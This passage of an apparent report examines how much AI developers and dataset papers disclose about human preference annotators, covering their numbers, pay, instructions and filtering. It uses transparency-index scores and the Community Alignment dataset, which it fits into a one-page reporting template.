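Papers that cite a dataset can also misreport how it was collected. Eldagla and colleagues introduce Community Alignment as "a five-country, 15,000-participant study", but the 15,000 people answered the separate YouGov survey, and 3,603 annotators made the comparisons in the dataset. A reader could conclude that the annotator pool was more than four times its real size and much more representative of each country's population than it was.

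Some information can only come from the people who reuse the data. Eldagla and colleagues kept conversations in English, required at least 50 usable pairs per person and then sampled 200 users. Given how Meta assigned languages, these users were presumably all in the United States or India, so the original paper's description of its annotators no longer fits them. The researchers report their filters, although the crowdsourcing item doesn't require them to.

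Conferences could close much of this gap by also asking authors who use existing datasets where readers can find out how people made the labels and whose labels remain after filtering. Authors could usually answer in two or three sentences.

### What the large developers disclose

Companies choose what to include in their models' technical reports and system cards. Chalkidis examined such documents for six model families up to August 2025. The review used ten questions about goals, annotators and data, and graded each answer from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete). Chalkidis found detailed answers only for the GPT, Claude and Llama families, all from their early projects. OpenAI published its full annotator instructions for InstructGPT. Anthropic published excerpts from its instructions and released its comparisons, and Meta reported a total of about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. OpenAI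 said it had collected more comparisons for GPT-4, but not who made them.

Google's reports on Gemini were vague from the first version. They mention attention to diversity in gender, age and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", which may or may not include preference data. They also state that all data met Google DeepMind's best practices, which draw on the Partnership on AI's guidance. That guidance includes a living wage requirement, but readers can't check whether Google's vendors met it. Chalkidis found nothing in the reports on the number of comparisons or how Google filtered them. The documents for Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen contain nothing about hiring annotators.

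Chalkidis warns that human work disappears from view when companies stop describing it, but also offers explanations other than secrecy. Developers have turned their attention to reasoning and agents, may have nothing new to report about human feedback, and increasingly use feedback from models. In any of these cases, a company could still say in one sentence that its methods hadn't changed or that models now made most of the comparisons.

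Recent documents have added little. Anthropic's September 2026 system card describes its "data work platforms" in much the same terms as the May 2025 card for Claude 4. OpenAI's 2026 summary for GPT-6 Astra does not give the number of comparisons.

The most systematic comparison of companies is an annual index of how much they reveal about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Two people scored each company independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies earned about 41% of the points, and awarding points at random at that rate would have produced 52% agreement. The scorers' agreement was 78% of the way from that chance level to full agreement.

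Three indicators concern data labour. A company earns one point for naming its five largest sources of new human-made data, one for publishing the instructions for each, and one for describing how it treats the workers. That description must state their pay, any country where at least a quarter of them live, and the protections they have.

The *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, the university centre behind the index, gave Anthropic none of the three points. Anthropic acknowledged using internal teams and outside vendors but called further details proprietary. The scorers found plenty of information on wellbeing standards for workers but none on pay. They gave no credit for the instructions Anthropic published in 2022, because nobody outside the company can tell whether it still uses them. The centre's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists OpenAI's instructions as "Not disclosed"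 and gives the company zero for labour practices.

These indicators belong to a group of 12 on how companies acquire data. The average score for the group was 31%, with OpenAI at 8%, Anthropic at 25% and Google at 33%. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI scored 0%. IBM scored 100% and AI21 Labs 92%, so full disclosure is possible. But a company with a high score may have disclosed little about annotators, since several companies earned credit in the 2024 index by stating that they used no human labour.

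A company can also earn the labour point by disclosing that it doesn't know how its workers are treated. This rewards ignorance, although the admission would itself be informative. A company earns a point for publishing its wages, however low they are. The index's own example of a good answer includes a vendor that pays Kenyan workers 15,000 shillings a month, which is 37% of the living wage given earlier for smaller Kenyan cities.

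The average score for the whole index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Much of the fall may come from stricter scoring, because Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged. But some companies also withdrew information they had published. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report dropped from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

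### Reasons for secrecy

Companies most often cite competition as their reason for withholding these details. Anthropic told the index's researchers that it was protecting "competitive advantages and intellectual property". This is a fair reason to withhold current instructions, but a less convincing one to withhold pay. A rival could use a pay scale to lure annotators away, but vendors already advertise their rates to anyone looking for work. A company could publish its instructions a year late, when a rival would gain little from them. IBM's example doesn't prove that disclosure is harmless, because IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may value openness about training data more than chatbot users do.

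Annotators could cheat without being caught if they knew which questions were gold questions, or how many identical choices trigger an investigation. That justifies keeping live gold questions and detection thresholds secret. A company can still publish the instructions, since every annotator has already read them. It can also report how many gold questions it used, the pass mark and how many people failed, and release the questions once it has retired them.

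Publishing individual records poses a serious privacy risk. Suppose a dataset lists each annotator's country, age band, gender, level of education and ethnic group. With five countries, five age bands, two genders, four levels of education and four ethnic groups, there are 800 combinations. A pool of 3,603 annotators would average fewer than five per combination, and many would be the only person in theirs. A colleague might then recognise them from their conversations. A requester can merge small groups or publish only aggregate figures, such as the average wage in each country or the number of people removed, which would rarely identify anyone.

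In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google argues that detailed reporting on training datasets "can bring security vulnerabilities". It was answering a question about public datasets, but the argument could extend to annotators, since someone who knew exactly who labelled a model's data might bribe them to favour certain answers. Publishing annotators' countries and wages would hardly help such an attacker. Wan and colleagues point out that Google and Anthropic both describe how they protect their models from theft, which seems at least as sensitive.

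A vendor's contract may also forbid disclosure, but the requester helps write that contract and can insist on the right to publish the number of workers, their pay and their locations without naming the vendor.

Some companies may not have published details of their data collection because they haven't made the effort. After Wan and colleagues sent companies their provisional scores, the companies clarified or added information on an average of 19 indicators, and their scores rose by almost ten points. Customers who ask for these details before buying a model might get more of them than the public does now.

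### A reporting template, filled in for Community Alignment

Zhang and colleagues published far more about the annotators who produced Community Alignment than most developers publish about theirs, so the dataset is a good test of a one-page template. The last column lists what someone planning to reuse the data should look up in the paper's appendices or ask the researchers.

Zhang and colleagues describe samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in all five countries, but only 2,215 of the 3,603 participants are in the balanced subsets. They also report that 44% of annotations include an explanation, although annotators explained only 28% of their choices in the main phase. Both figures can be right if about 22% of the annotations come from the training phase, when people explained every choice. Anyone who wants only the work of trained annotators may therefore need to check whether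 the download includes training conversations.

| Item | Community Alignment | Look up or ask |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To record how people's preferences differ | Uses the researchers advise against |
| Instructions | Choose the answer you personally prefer; written in English | Full text, screenshots, changes between waves |
| Answers compared | Four; in the first turn, three varied ones and a default | Source of the answers in later turns |
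| Dates | Two waves, spring and autumn 2025 | Wave of each comparison |
| Recruitment | A data-labelling platform in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Platform's name and contract terms |
| Filters | Language tests; targets for age, gender, education and ethnicity | Number who applied, number who failed |
| Annotators | 3,603 people; 2,215 in the balanced subsets | Number per country and language |
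| Known imbalances | 69% men in India; 77% with post-secondary education in the US | Full table for each country |
| Pay | Fixed hourly rate of $28 to $90, by country and education | Rate for each group; pay for training and waiting |
| Measured time | Hourly pay, so the wage doesn't depend on an estimate | Median and slowest tenth, per conversation |
| Training | Ten tasks, with attention tests and questions allowed | Whether the released data includes them |
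| Removals | More than 350 people, for failed tests, poor explanations or apparent AI use | Number for each reason and country |
| Quality checks | Each group had to pass 85% of attention tests; auditors graded explanations | Results for each group |
| Agreement | At least ten annotators on each of 2,582 prompts | Agreement rate, before and after removals |
| Comparisons per person | 233,319 in total; median of 67 per person | Share made by the busiest tenth |
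| Ethics review and notice | – | Board and decision, or reason for no review; text of the notice |
| Licence | Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 | How annotators can withdraw their data |
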